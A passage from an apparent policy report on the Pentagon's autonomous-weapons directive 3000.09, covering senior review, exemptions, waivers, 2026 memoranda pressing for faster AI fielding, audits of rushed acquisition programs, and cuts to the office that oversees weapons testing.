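| Monitoring | No separate requirement | A way to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

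The DOT&E director does not sign either approval. The director's office has a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers, and it evaluates the testing of systems under its oversight. But the directive does not prevent the three senior officials from approving a weapon whose testing the director considers inadequate.

For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering the actual product. For other programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. The definition explicitly includes prototypes and middle-tier programs, so they also need the second review before operational use.

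An approved weapon needs a new review if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and the differences put it outside the earlier approval. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS warned that requiring a new review every time a model is retrained could become an insurmountable barrier. It suggested that reviewers approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. The 2023 text leaves room for this approach, because the scope of the first approval determines which changes need a second one. A broad approval would let engineers update a drone quickly, but it would make routine retesting more important.

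It is unclear how often the Pentagon has carried out these senior reviews. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In 2022 CSIS wrote that no Pentagon organization had even tried to put a weapon through the process. In September 2023, however, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Outsiders therefore can't tell how long reviews take, how many weapons fail them, or whether a spending deadline has ever rushed a review.

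### Exemptions and AI that proposes targets

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions.
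- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as some jammers do.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's testing rules. An office that gets an exemption must still produce the test evidence, but the senior officials do not have to check it.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be wide. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depends on the word "defending". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defense and fight an enemy tank formation that it happened to meet, because the tanks would count as equipment even with people inside.

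The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles to cover networked weapons with a remote human supervisor. Such a weapon may still fire if the network fails. That could save a base whose communications an enemy has jammed, but it could also allow a technical fault to kill someone. Realistic tests should therefore include a lost connection.

The directive does not apply at all to some other systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion causes the most difficulty with AI, because software can influence which people and vehicles the military attacks without being part of a missile or drone.

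Suppose a program combines satellite images and radio intercepts, ranks 200 vehicles as possible targets, and sends the list to an officer. The officer approves 40, and crews attack them with guided missiles. Each missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. The ranking software may not count as a weapon. But if the officer spends ten seconds on each vehicle, the software greatly influences which ones are attacked.

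CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should fall under the directive. Officials usually apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the force, even though it is worded around who selects the target. CSIS proposes that the definition cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including one that directs other weapons. This would cover a program that orders strikes by itself, but not clearly the ranking program in the example, where an officer approves every target.

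Just Security also found it unclear whether the directive covers AI planning tools and urged the Pentagon to clarify this. Other test rules still apply to these tools, including the requirement for operational testing across all acquisition routes. But the Pentagon's AI testing manual currently excludes generative AI, so a chatbot-like tool that suggests targets could fall outside both the directive and the manual's detailed procedures. This gap is more than theoretical because the Pentagon's Agent Network uses AI agents to present options to commanders.

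### A clearer path, with limited openness

Supporters of the 2023 revision think it can speed up development because program managers know what they have to prove. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS said the earlier version required a review without explaining how to start one. He told Breaking Defense that the revision was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association expected the clearer criteria to make approval easier. On this view, the directive helps a program under time pressure if its manager reads it early enough to plan the tests.

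Human Rights Watch objected that officials can waive the reviews and keep them secret, and that "appropriate" judgment remains undefined. The group wants a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or target people, so no amount of testing would resolve its objection to them. But its criticism of the secrecy is valid even if one accepts such weapons. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the Pentagon presented the revision as part of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader". It could publish the number of reviews and waivers each year without revealing what any weapon can do.

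The group also regards "sufficient confidence" as weaker than the 2012 text, which sought to "ensure" that systems were robust. This objection is less convincing, because the section on testing still contains the word "ensure" and no affordable number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will not fail. "Sufficient confidence" describes more accurately what testers can provide. But the directive doesn't attach a number to it, so officials can decide what is sufficient after they know how much time they have.

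Another complaint is that the new definition of an unintended engagement may leave out some failures. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The new one covers force "against" them, which could exclude a strike that hits the right target but harms people nearby. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The current wording also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so testers should still record at least the serious cases as failures.

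### Where a deadline could bend the policy

An office in a hurry can avoid senior review by classifying its weapon as semi-autonomous. That classification may be accurate, because the definition depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Just Security notes that some weapons that can act autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator makes the final decision to attack.

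The program's documents should record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding. This takes far less time than getting three signatures, so a deadline makes it tempting to treat doubtful cases as exempt. Just Security describes one such case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular group of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the group has scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

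The classification also affects what the test results mean. Suppose an operator approves each attack and catches nine out of ten errors. An update that removes this step makes wrong attacks ten times as common, even though the classifier is the same. The directive requires a new approval before commanders use the updated weapon, unless another exemption applies, and test results from the supervised version cannot support that approval by themselves.

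The deputy secretary of defense may waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Any of the four officials who sign approvals can request the waiver, but a program office cannot. Money that expires on September 30 is a budget problem and would be hard to describe as an urgent military need. A fielding date is a more plausible reason, particularly in wartime.

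The waiver covers the section on senior review and the matching paragraph in the general policy, but not the section on testing. A program with a waiver must therefore still test its weapon, although no senior official has to confirm under the directive that the results are good enough. The services must also still carry out a legal review, which is a separate duty.

Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. It partly addresses Human Rights Watch's 2023 criticism,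 but the committees may learn of a weapon only after troops have begun using it.

A spending deadline can affect senior review most directly by leading an office to sign a contract before the review takes place, which can happen without breaking any rule. The directive requires approval before formal development and before fielding, but not before an office obligates money. It also doesn't cover early research. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that it excluded science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

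An office with $100 million in expiring research money could sign a contract for design and prototypes in September and hold the preliminary design review the following spring. Senior officials would then decide whether development could continue. If they refused, the unused money would have expired, and the office could not spend it on a different weapon. Knowing this, the officials might be more willing to accept a weak test plan.

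An early contract can help the review, because a prototype gives reviewers something to examine and early research may reveal faults at low cost. Ordering production before the second review is riskier, since the government may own hundreds of weapons by the time officials see the operational test results. The directive still requires officials to refuse a weapon that does not meet the criteria, but refusing it after production is expensive.

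If the Pentagon buys a weapon, such as a drone, that a company has already designed, the department may have no formal development phase of its own to review. It would then have to rely almost entirely on the check before fielding, when the least time is left before troops need the weapon.

### The missing 2026 update

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, so nobody outside the government can compare its testing clauses with those of an update. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it.

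The memorandum orders agencies to accelerate AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. Its paragraph on Directive 3000.09 refers to the chain of command but does not mention human judgment, senior review or waivers. Officials could therefore keep or weaken the present safeguards and still claim to have followed it.

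Other parts of the memorandum could help testers. It set a 120-day deadline, which fell on October 3, for officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This contract term is valuable even when an office is rushing to sign, because an unannounced model update could make months of test results useless.

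A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risk of a rushed rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops if the new version "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He also asked about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which the present directive may not cover. He warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict US bases. Testing against deception is therefore important even for a weapon that rarely fails by accident.

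Congress has also considered putting the safeguards into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill would codify senior review and specify testing criteria. A defense secretary could then not remove the review simply by issuing a new directive. The bill would also require systems to record how they selected targets, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses. It would give DOT&E more work in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version would order another update of the directive, with fewer details and more discretion for the Pentagon.

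### The orders for speed

Hegseth had been pressing for faster AI adoption since the start of the year. A January 2026 strategy memorandum set "aggressive timelines" for a series of AI projects and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy*. Such barriers could include both duplicate paperwork and reviews that catch dangerous faults, so officials who apply the strategy have to tell the two apart.

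Liang reports that on January 9 Hegseth also ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. It does not by itself remove senior review, because department policy can still require approval for a lawful weapon, but it makes vendors' own terms less likely to provide an extra safeguard. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

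The counter-drone memorandum that the Pentagon released on October 2 puts more direct pressure on reviewers by requiring them to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up protection against drones. The memorandum is also meant to cut the time for approving software to run on military networks from months to days or weeks.

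That faster approval is for systems that have already gone through testing and validation, so it does not replace the tests. The memorandum keeps weapon safety reviews and makes the Pentagon's counter-drone task force a shared source of technical data and hazard assessments for them. If a reviewer can reuse a sound assessment from another base, the review takes less time without reducing safety. Many counter-drone weapons would also qualify for the base-defense exemption from senior review, so that review was probably not what delayed them.

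The corrected counter-drone guidance of November 5 instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This could expose pointless delays, but it also means that a reviewer who needs two more weeks of tests must report a risk. Vincent mentions no similar report for a reviewer who approves a weapon too early. The pressure to act quickly comes from the drone threat rather than from expiring money.

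The new version also drops a sentence about coordinating "a fielding review" with a particular Pentagon lawyer. According to a footnote, the correction was meant to delete references to that lawyer's position, and legal reviews still go to the general counsel's office by another route. The deletion is therefore not good evidence that the Pentagon has dropped the fielding review.

Software guidance that took effect on September 8 encourages developers to use AI to write military software faster, while making checks more explicit. Under the guidance, "AI-generated code will be considered unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). This code must go through the same review and security testing as other code, and a person must approve any change to safety-critical functions. Before deploying an AI capability, officials must verify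 that its performance benchmarks and the measures against its risks are sufficient, and they must keep monitoring it in use.

Developers must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. These records could help testers work out which earlier results still apply after an update. Under the guidance, each part of the department decides what risks a particular use involves, so the benchmarks for a targeting tool could be demanding or easy. Neither Harper nor Vincent reports any waiver of Directive 3000.09 in the software guidance or the counter-drone memoranda.

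The next fixed date is October 1, 2027, by which a memorandum of November 30 calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Fiscal 2028 begins the same day, so drone offices will face this target just as money available only through fiscal 2027 expires. If they cut a test short that September, it will be hard to tell which deadline was responsible.

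## Audits of fast programs, and whether testing causes delay

Auditors of the Pentagon's earlier attempts to speed up weapon buying found that programs that took a fast route with unfinished technology often ended up late. In most of the delayed programs that DOT&E studied, tests had revealed faults in the weapon, so officials who blame testing for slow programs have only weak support. This evidence mainly concerns the testing and fielding links. It comes more from large weapons than from AI tools, and it rarely shows whether a spending deadline caused the haste.

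### Fast starts with unfinished technology

GAO uses a nine-level scale of technology readiness to judge whether a program is ready for the middle tier's five-year pace. It generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when engineers have shown it working in realistic conditions.

GAO's July 2026 assessment found that 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 with technologies below that level. Some were at level 3 or 4, which usually means laboratory work. Seven of eight such programs that remained in the middle tier in 2026 still had immature technology.

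The five-year limit did not make the technology mature any sooner. Two hypersonic missile programs delayed leaving the middle tier by at least a year. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement program moved to the ordinary route and now expects to deliver its first usable capability 14 years after it started in the middle tier. GAO's June 2025 assessment had already described programs spending their time in the middle tier developing immature technology. Some planned to deliver a first capability several years after leaving it, according to MeriTalk.

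The F-15EX fighter did much better. It entered the middle tier with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO takes this as evidence that mature technology makes speed possible. That is plausible, but the F-15EX is also an updated version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so it would probably have been quick on any acquisition route.

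Eleven programs started on the fast route without identifying which new technologies they depended on. One was the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle. The Army identified the vehicle's critical technologies seven years after putting it on the middle tier, then judged several of them immature.

The readiness scale suits AI less well than it suits engines or armor, because an image classifier can reach a high level by working in one realistic setting and still need months of testing in others.

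The clearest sign of missing tests is in cybersecurity. Most of the middle-tier prototyping programs told GAO that they had not completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments and did not plan to before moving to another acquisition route. Because guidance only recommended completing the assessments before that move, the programs may not have broken a rule, and some may complete them later. The gap matters for AI systems because an enemy who gets into the network may be able to tamper with the model or its data.

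GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technologies at the start of fast "middle tier" programs or develop immature ones separately. The department agreed. Its current policy says the middle tier is not for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, but it sets no minimum level of maturity.

### Building before the tests are finished

Concurrency means production that overlaps with testing. A little of it is normal, since operational testers need items built to the production standard. The risk grows with the number that the factory has already finished when testers find a fault. As a rough guide, the expected extra cost is

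N × p × (r − b),

where N is the number already built, p is the chance that tests reveal a fault that needs new hardware, r is the cost of repairing a finished item, and b is the cost of including the same fix during construction. Suppose that for an aircraft p is 50 percent, r is $4 million and b is $1 million. With three aircraft built, the expected extra cost is $4.5 million. With 300 built, it is $450 million.

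Software is usually cheaper to repair, because one corrected version can go to every aircraft. But a better classifier may need a better camera or a faster processor, which adds hardware costs. The formula also leaves out any harm the fault causes before someone finds it.

The F-35 fighter, which entered service in 2015, is the best-known case of concurrency. In March 2016, DOT&E's director, J. Michael Gilmore, told Congress that the program would not be ready for operational testing until mid-2018, a year later than expected. The Fiscal Times' *Add Yet Another Year to the F-35's Timeline of Delays* (2016) lists the jet's vulnerability to cyberattacks among the reasons, along with radar software that made the system restart once every four hours of flight.

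In the meantime, the Pentagon kept buying the F-35 in low-rate lots. It approved full-rate production in March 2024, nine years after the jet entered service and a month after DOT&E had reported serious shortcomings, according to Defense Daily. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered hundreds of jets. If repairing one fault costs an extra $1 million per jet, repairing 500 jets costs an extra $500 million.

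The full-rate production decision came after DOT&E's report, as the law requires. But this requirement did not keep the number of aircraft small, because the Pentagon could keep ordering "low-rate" lots year after year. Similarly, a service that wants thousands of drones could buy many of them before anyone makes a full-rate decision.

The F-35 program office also tried to shorten testing by proposing to end the development phase early and move unfinished work into a later upgrade program. POGO's *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight* reports that DOT&E called the plan "not executable due to inadequate test resources". POGO saw the proposal as a way to hide delays and cost overruns while buying more jets each year.

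Testing and production overlap much less for the MQ-25, the Navy's carrier-based refueling drone. It first flew in April 2026, and the program got approval in May to start production. The Navy plans to acquire three production aircraft before developmental testing ends in early 2028. It will then have about two years to fix problems before the full-rate production decision. GAO warned of higher costs and further delays if tests lead to design changes, but with only three aircraft the risk is limited. The cybersecurity tests are more of a concern because the program does not plan to finish them until October 2028, well after production starts.

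The Pentagon's plan for the reconciliation funds forecast a $100 million award for the MQ-25 in March 2026, but the aircraft had not yet flown by then. Program officials told GAO that they had postponed the production decision until after the first flight. The Navy thus seems to have scheduled the decision around a test. It gave up little by waiting, since it still expected to sign the first production contract in the summer, before the October cut.

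By early 2026 the Navy had deployed 11 of the current version of the MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, and had seven more in production. It did not expect to finish operational testing of that version until May, eight months later than the date GAO had reported a year before. In September 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had deployed Tritons with unresolved technical problems that could prevent it from accomplishing certain missions.

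The program office replied that the aircraft had flown more than 15,000 operational hours and had largely met its monthly mission requirements for the past year. The office had also delivered more than 20 software updates since 2023. Both accounts can be true, because an aircraft can do most routine work well and still be unable to perform the missions that the faults affect. Commanders got useful surveillance years earlier than if they had waited for testing to finish, but they needed to know which missions to avoid.

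None of these audits separately measures the performance of an aircraft's AI or autonomy software. Even a serious software problem would barely show up in cost growth, because software accounts for about 1 percent of the MQ-25's total acquisition cost and 7 percent of the Triton's.

### The case for speed

The strongest argument for faster buying is how long the ordinary route takes. GAO found that 43 major programs took an average of 11 years to reach initial operational capability, the point at which some units have a usable version. Another 17 programs that had not yet reached it were expected to take more than 12 years.

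The average also rose after the Pentagon reorganized its buying in January 2020 to make it faster. GAO put it at 10 years for 82 major programs in May 2019 and about 12 years for 79 programs in June 2025. The comparison is somewhat biased against the reforms, because the law excludes middle-tier programs from the definition of a major program. If the quickest projects moved to the middle tier, the average for the remaining programs would rise even if none of them became slower.

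Long development is a particular problem for AI. A program that takes 12 years and delivers in 2026 began in 2014, before researchers invented the model design behind today's chatbots. If its requirements have not changed, a thorough test can confirm only that the system does what the military wanted in 2014.

While a program is delayed, troops go without the equipment. A draft appendix to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) describes ATIRCM, a system the Army was developing in the 1990s to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. In 2009 the system still performed poorly and was unreliable, but the Pentagon authorized 83 of them for Chinook helicopters to meet an urgent need. A crew facing such missiles may reasonably prefer an unreliable defense to none.

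Slow programs can also fail completely. OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites, spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback, so the long schedule had not produced a careful process. Earlier, the Army terminated 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010, according to an Army study that Gilmore cited in a 2011 article. Even excluding the largest of them, it had spent over $1 billion a year since 1996 on programs it eventually canceled.

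The Pentagon answered these complaints with its November 2025 reform. In a memorandum, the defense secretary renamed the defense acquisition system the "warfighting acquisition system" and ordered changes to both buying and testing. For testing, the department is to modernize infrastructure, reduce oversight, streamline requirements and adopt a more adaptable approach.

The accompanying Acquisition Transformation Strategy calls for test plans that fit the size and type of each program, and for experiments with systems as close as possible to the real product. It also calls for plans to mature the technology in middle-tier programs. It proposes exploring a new route for "kill chains", the linked sensors, software and weapons that find and attack a target. The strategy notes that no fully funded route exists for building, testing and delivering kill chains within 24 months using commercial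 products. Many military AI tools would be part of such a chain.

Congress supported much of this in its fiscal 2026 defense policy law, which requires the acquisition system to put users' needs first and to confirm those needs through experiments and repeated improvement.

Parts of the reform could improve the evidence from testing as well as speed up delivery. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically withheld their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. Sharing results on the day of the test would save time without cutting any trials. The Army also uses digital models of its vehicle test ranges to run far more trials than it could on the ground and to simulate weather not present at the range.

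Combat use can also add to the evidence. In June 2025, the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, and they guided accurately and worked as intended. DOT&E then removed the bomb from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Fourteen independent successes alone would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the bomb fails less than about 19 percent of the time, so removing it from the list made sense only when combined with earlier tests.

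The audits offer less support for the reform's plan to reduce oversight. GAO has studied 14 companies known for developing complex products quickly, and they test more often than the Pentagon does. They build a first version with the most essential features, try it with users, and repeat. GAO chose these companies partly for their success, so its study cannot show that their methods caused that success, and a carmaker can collect user feedback more easily than a military service preparing for a future war. Still, the companies are evidence that developers can test often and deliver quickly.

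In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies for major and middle-tier programs largely lacked the practices in that model, such as involving testers from the start and testing in repeated cycles. GAO also found no evidence in the documents of selected programs that they had used these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

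### Does testing cause the delay?

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff on the grounds that the office slowed the delivery of weapons. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said that the office adds value but "is burdensome", and that scaling back its scope might make sense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, suspected that the cut was meant to keep failures from being found.

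The claim that testing causes delay can mean that a program with a weapon ready to test must wait because testers lack a range, a target or working instruments. It can also mean that a test reveals that the weapon does not work, and engineers need time to fix it. Less testing would remove the delay in both cases, but in the second it would leave the fault in the weapon.

DOT&E tried to determine whether testing causes delays. A 2011 review covered 40 major programs with significant delays. Testing contributed to the delays in only seven, and a testing problem was not a principal cause in any of those, according to ExecutiveGov. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) expanded the work to 115 programs. These were the programs on the office's 320-program oversight list that had a delay of at least six months and a full-rate production decision after 2000, excluding a few classified cases.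 The delays ranged from six months to 15 years.

| Cause of delay | Programs affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Faults that tests revealed | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Trouble conducting tests | 26 |

The numbers add up to more than 115 because most programs had several causes. All 26 programs that had trouble conducting tests also had at least one other cause of delay. In 17 programs, only operational testing found performance faults that added to the delay. If those programs had skipped operational testing, troops would probably have discovered the faults.

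That nearly happened with Spider, an Army system of networked munitions that soldiers control remotely. Developmental testers checked its technical requirements but not whether soldiers could operate it, and soldiers could not do so in operational tests from 2005 onward. The control software was complex, and in 2009 DOT&E judged the system neither effective nor suitable. After changes to the software and training, it passed in November 2012. The full-rate decision came seven years late, and almost all of that time went into making the weapon usable. An AI tool that gives its operators confusing advice could also pass its technical checks.

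THAAD, a missile defense system, had both kinds of delay. It missed its target in six flight tests in a row, and the test program stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. After flights resumed, testing delayed the program because the agency in charge could not develop practice targets fast enough, and two targets failed in 2008 and 2009.

DOT&E drafted an update of the study in 2018. Of the 39 delayed Army programs in its table, tests revealed faults in 31, and four had trouble conducting tests. The same four were listed with this trouble in 2014, so none of the programs DOT&E had added were among them.

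The Navy had this problem much more often, in 16 of the 43 delayed programs in the 2014 study. Ships, targets or the systems to be tested were often unavailable. This matters for autonomy because the largest drone purchases in the reconciliation plan are naval vessels. The shortage seems to persist. In 2026 GAO reported that a new version of the Navy's MK 54 torpedo might have to wait for its operational demonstration because the program was struggling to get a target, such as a submarine. More targets and test ships could therefore shorten the Navy's schedules without weakening any test, which supports the part of the November reform that modernizes infrastructure.

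At least seven of the 115 programs were uncrewed vehicles, including the Reaper, Global Hawk and Gray Eagle aircraft. Only two of the seven, Global Hawk and a Navy helicopter drone, had trouble conducting tests, in both cases because of a lack of vehicles to test.

The study has several weaknesses. DOT&E had a stake in the result, since its supporters expected a fight in Congress over the office's independence, as Inside Defense noted at the time. The study counted causes of delay rather than months, so a two-week wait for a range and a two-year redesign could each count once. It also included only programs that were already late, so it does not show how often on-time programs had the same trouble with tests.

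It also measured delay against the program's own schedule. If a manager plans a year of operational testing and the testers finish in a year, the study records no delay from testing, even though the troops waited that year. Its figures therefore can't show whether the planned process is too long, but they are evidence against the idea that testers regularly halt healthy programs.

A late production decision does not always delay deliveries to troops. The Air Force made its full-rate production decision on the Reaper more than seven years late, with no effect on deliveries. After a 2002 operational test showed that the Patriot air defense system did not meet all its key requirements, the Army kept buying Patriot missiles for years without a full-rate decision. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units performed well against simple missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing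 three airmen.

For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO, which is independent of DOT&E, asked the military services which programs had had serious disputes with DOT&E over testing. The services named 42 of the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal 2010 to 2014, or about 9 percent. GAO examined ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E generally had valid concerns in all ten. The services said that DOT&E had asked for some tests that went beyond what was necessary, without regard for limits on their resources.

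Most of the ten disputes caused little delay or added expense. Three were more serious, and resolving those over the F-35 and a new version of a destroyer added hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost of oversight was real but small compared with the price of either program. The services chose the 42 cases and GAO then examined the most significant ones, so the sample favors critics of DOT&E. That makes the finding that most disputes had little effect more convincing.

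No comparable count exists for recent programs or for AI. In its 2025 review of test policy, GAO called testing "the canary in the coal mine" and said that programs regularly begin with optimistic assumptions about performance that tests later prove wrong. Individual cases from 2026 are more mixed. The Triton's operational testing ended late partly because of software faults and partly because the program had to get a test range accredited. MQ-25 officials attributed a 26-month delay in finishing operational testing to difficulties building the first test aircraft and qualifying parts.

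Delay can also cut into testing. GAO observed in 2015 that program managers who are behind schedule may see fewer or later tests as a reasonable way to catch up. Its 2026 assessment contains a warning sign of this in eight major programs, which had postponed steps such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision in the past year without officially moving the date for first use by a similar amount. If they keep to that date, they will have less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

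One remedy is to look for faults earlier. DOT&E has observed that operational tests often reveal problems that developmental tests should have caught, because programs don't bring ordinary users and realistic threats together until the end. GAO's 2020 assessment found less schedule growth in programs that tested a complete prototype before settling the design. Well-run programs may be more likely both to test early and to limit delays, so early testing may not explain the whole difference. It is still a more promising way to save time than removing the tests that find the faults.

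### Where money comes into it

When auditors cite money as a reason for delay, the problem is usually too little funding. The Triton's next upgrade is 18 months late, and the program attributes the delay to a shortfall in its fiscal 2024 development funds. A Navy radar jammer could be delayed by up to a decade unless it gets more money. Insufficient funding also contributed to the torpedo's delays. None of these programs reported rushing a contract or cutting a test because its funds were about to expire.

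The lack of reported cases is weak evidence, because the auditors were not looking for them. GAO's questionnaire for its 2026 assessment went to 72 programs and covered schedules, development practices, software and cybersecurity. DOT&E's studies put funding, scheduling and management problems into one category, so readers can't tell which, if any, of the 72 programs in that category had problems with expiring funds.

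GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has to secure long-term money for a weapon early, sometimes before it knows what the military needs. This gives a program's supporters a reason to promise too much to win the money. Letting unspent money roll over would ease the separate pressure to spend before funds expire, but it might do nothing about the overpromising.

The 2026 assessment also contains a little evidence on the contract link. The jammer program office could not say how much of the software was finished, because the contractor had not supplied the data. The MQ-25 office had no access to data on the actual cost of building the aircraft under its fixed-price development contract, and it is now buying rights to technical documents so that more companies can compete for upgrades. A rushed contracting officer might leave out the terms that secure such data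 and rights. But the jammer contract followed almost four years of legal challenges by bidders, so weak access to data can occur without a September rush.

Staff losses could also explain some shortcuts. Of 48 programs GAO reviewed in detail, 37 reported staff reductions and 12 reported heavier workloads. One program lost 38 percent of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them.

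GAO selects programs mainly for their cost and leaves out classified ones, so small AI tools rarely appear in these audits. The older record is also harder for outsiders to check because DOT&E removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, though POGO has put copies in its archive.

To find out whether expiring funds led to less thorough testing, auditors would need to compare similar programs whose money expired on different dates. GAO already collects the programs' schedules and test plans. It would also need to record the date each program's money expired, the date of each contract, and any tests officials dropped or postponed in the weeks between those dates.

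## Audits of the offices that oversee testing and AI

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to cut its civilian staff to 30. GAO found a year later that the office could no longer oversee weapon tests as closely as before. In October 2026, GAO reported that the team promoting the safe use of AI across the department had filled only three of its ten jobs. These audits measure how many people were available to check new systems, so they mostly concern testing and fielding. They do not measure how well any weapon works, and expiring funds did not reduce either office's capacity.

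### The order and its reasons

Hegseth gave the order in a memorandum dated May 27, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It allowed the office 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff, with no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career civil servants. Within seven days, layoff notices had to go out and contracting officers had to end all contractor support. After 60 days, DOT&E could ask for some of that support back with the deputy secretary's approval.

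Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the office cost roughly $377 million a year to run. The order would therefore cut its budget by about 80 percent. The saving equals about 0.2 percent of the reconciliation funds that Congress provided that summer.

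The memorandum does not name the redundant functions. A former senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* pointed out that it also does not explain who conducted the study or why 30 was the right number. Greg Zacharias, the former chief scientist at DOT&E, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that spreading new testing technologies to the services was an example of work the law does not require. He said the services lacked the people to do this themselves. This work may matter more for AI than for trucks or artillery because many AI test methods are still immature.

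Hegseth later gave a broader argument for accepting less scrutiny. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That means the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases if troops got useful equipment sooner. This can be a good trade, but operational testers measure operational risk, so cutting their oversight makes it harder to tell whether the trade is working.

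### How many people were left

GAO's June 2026 review lists the civilian positions that the Pentagon authorized in each part of the office. The totals in the last row are sums of GAO's figures.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
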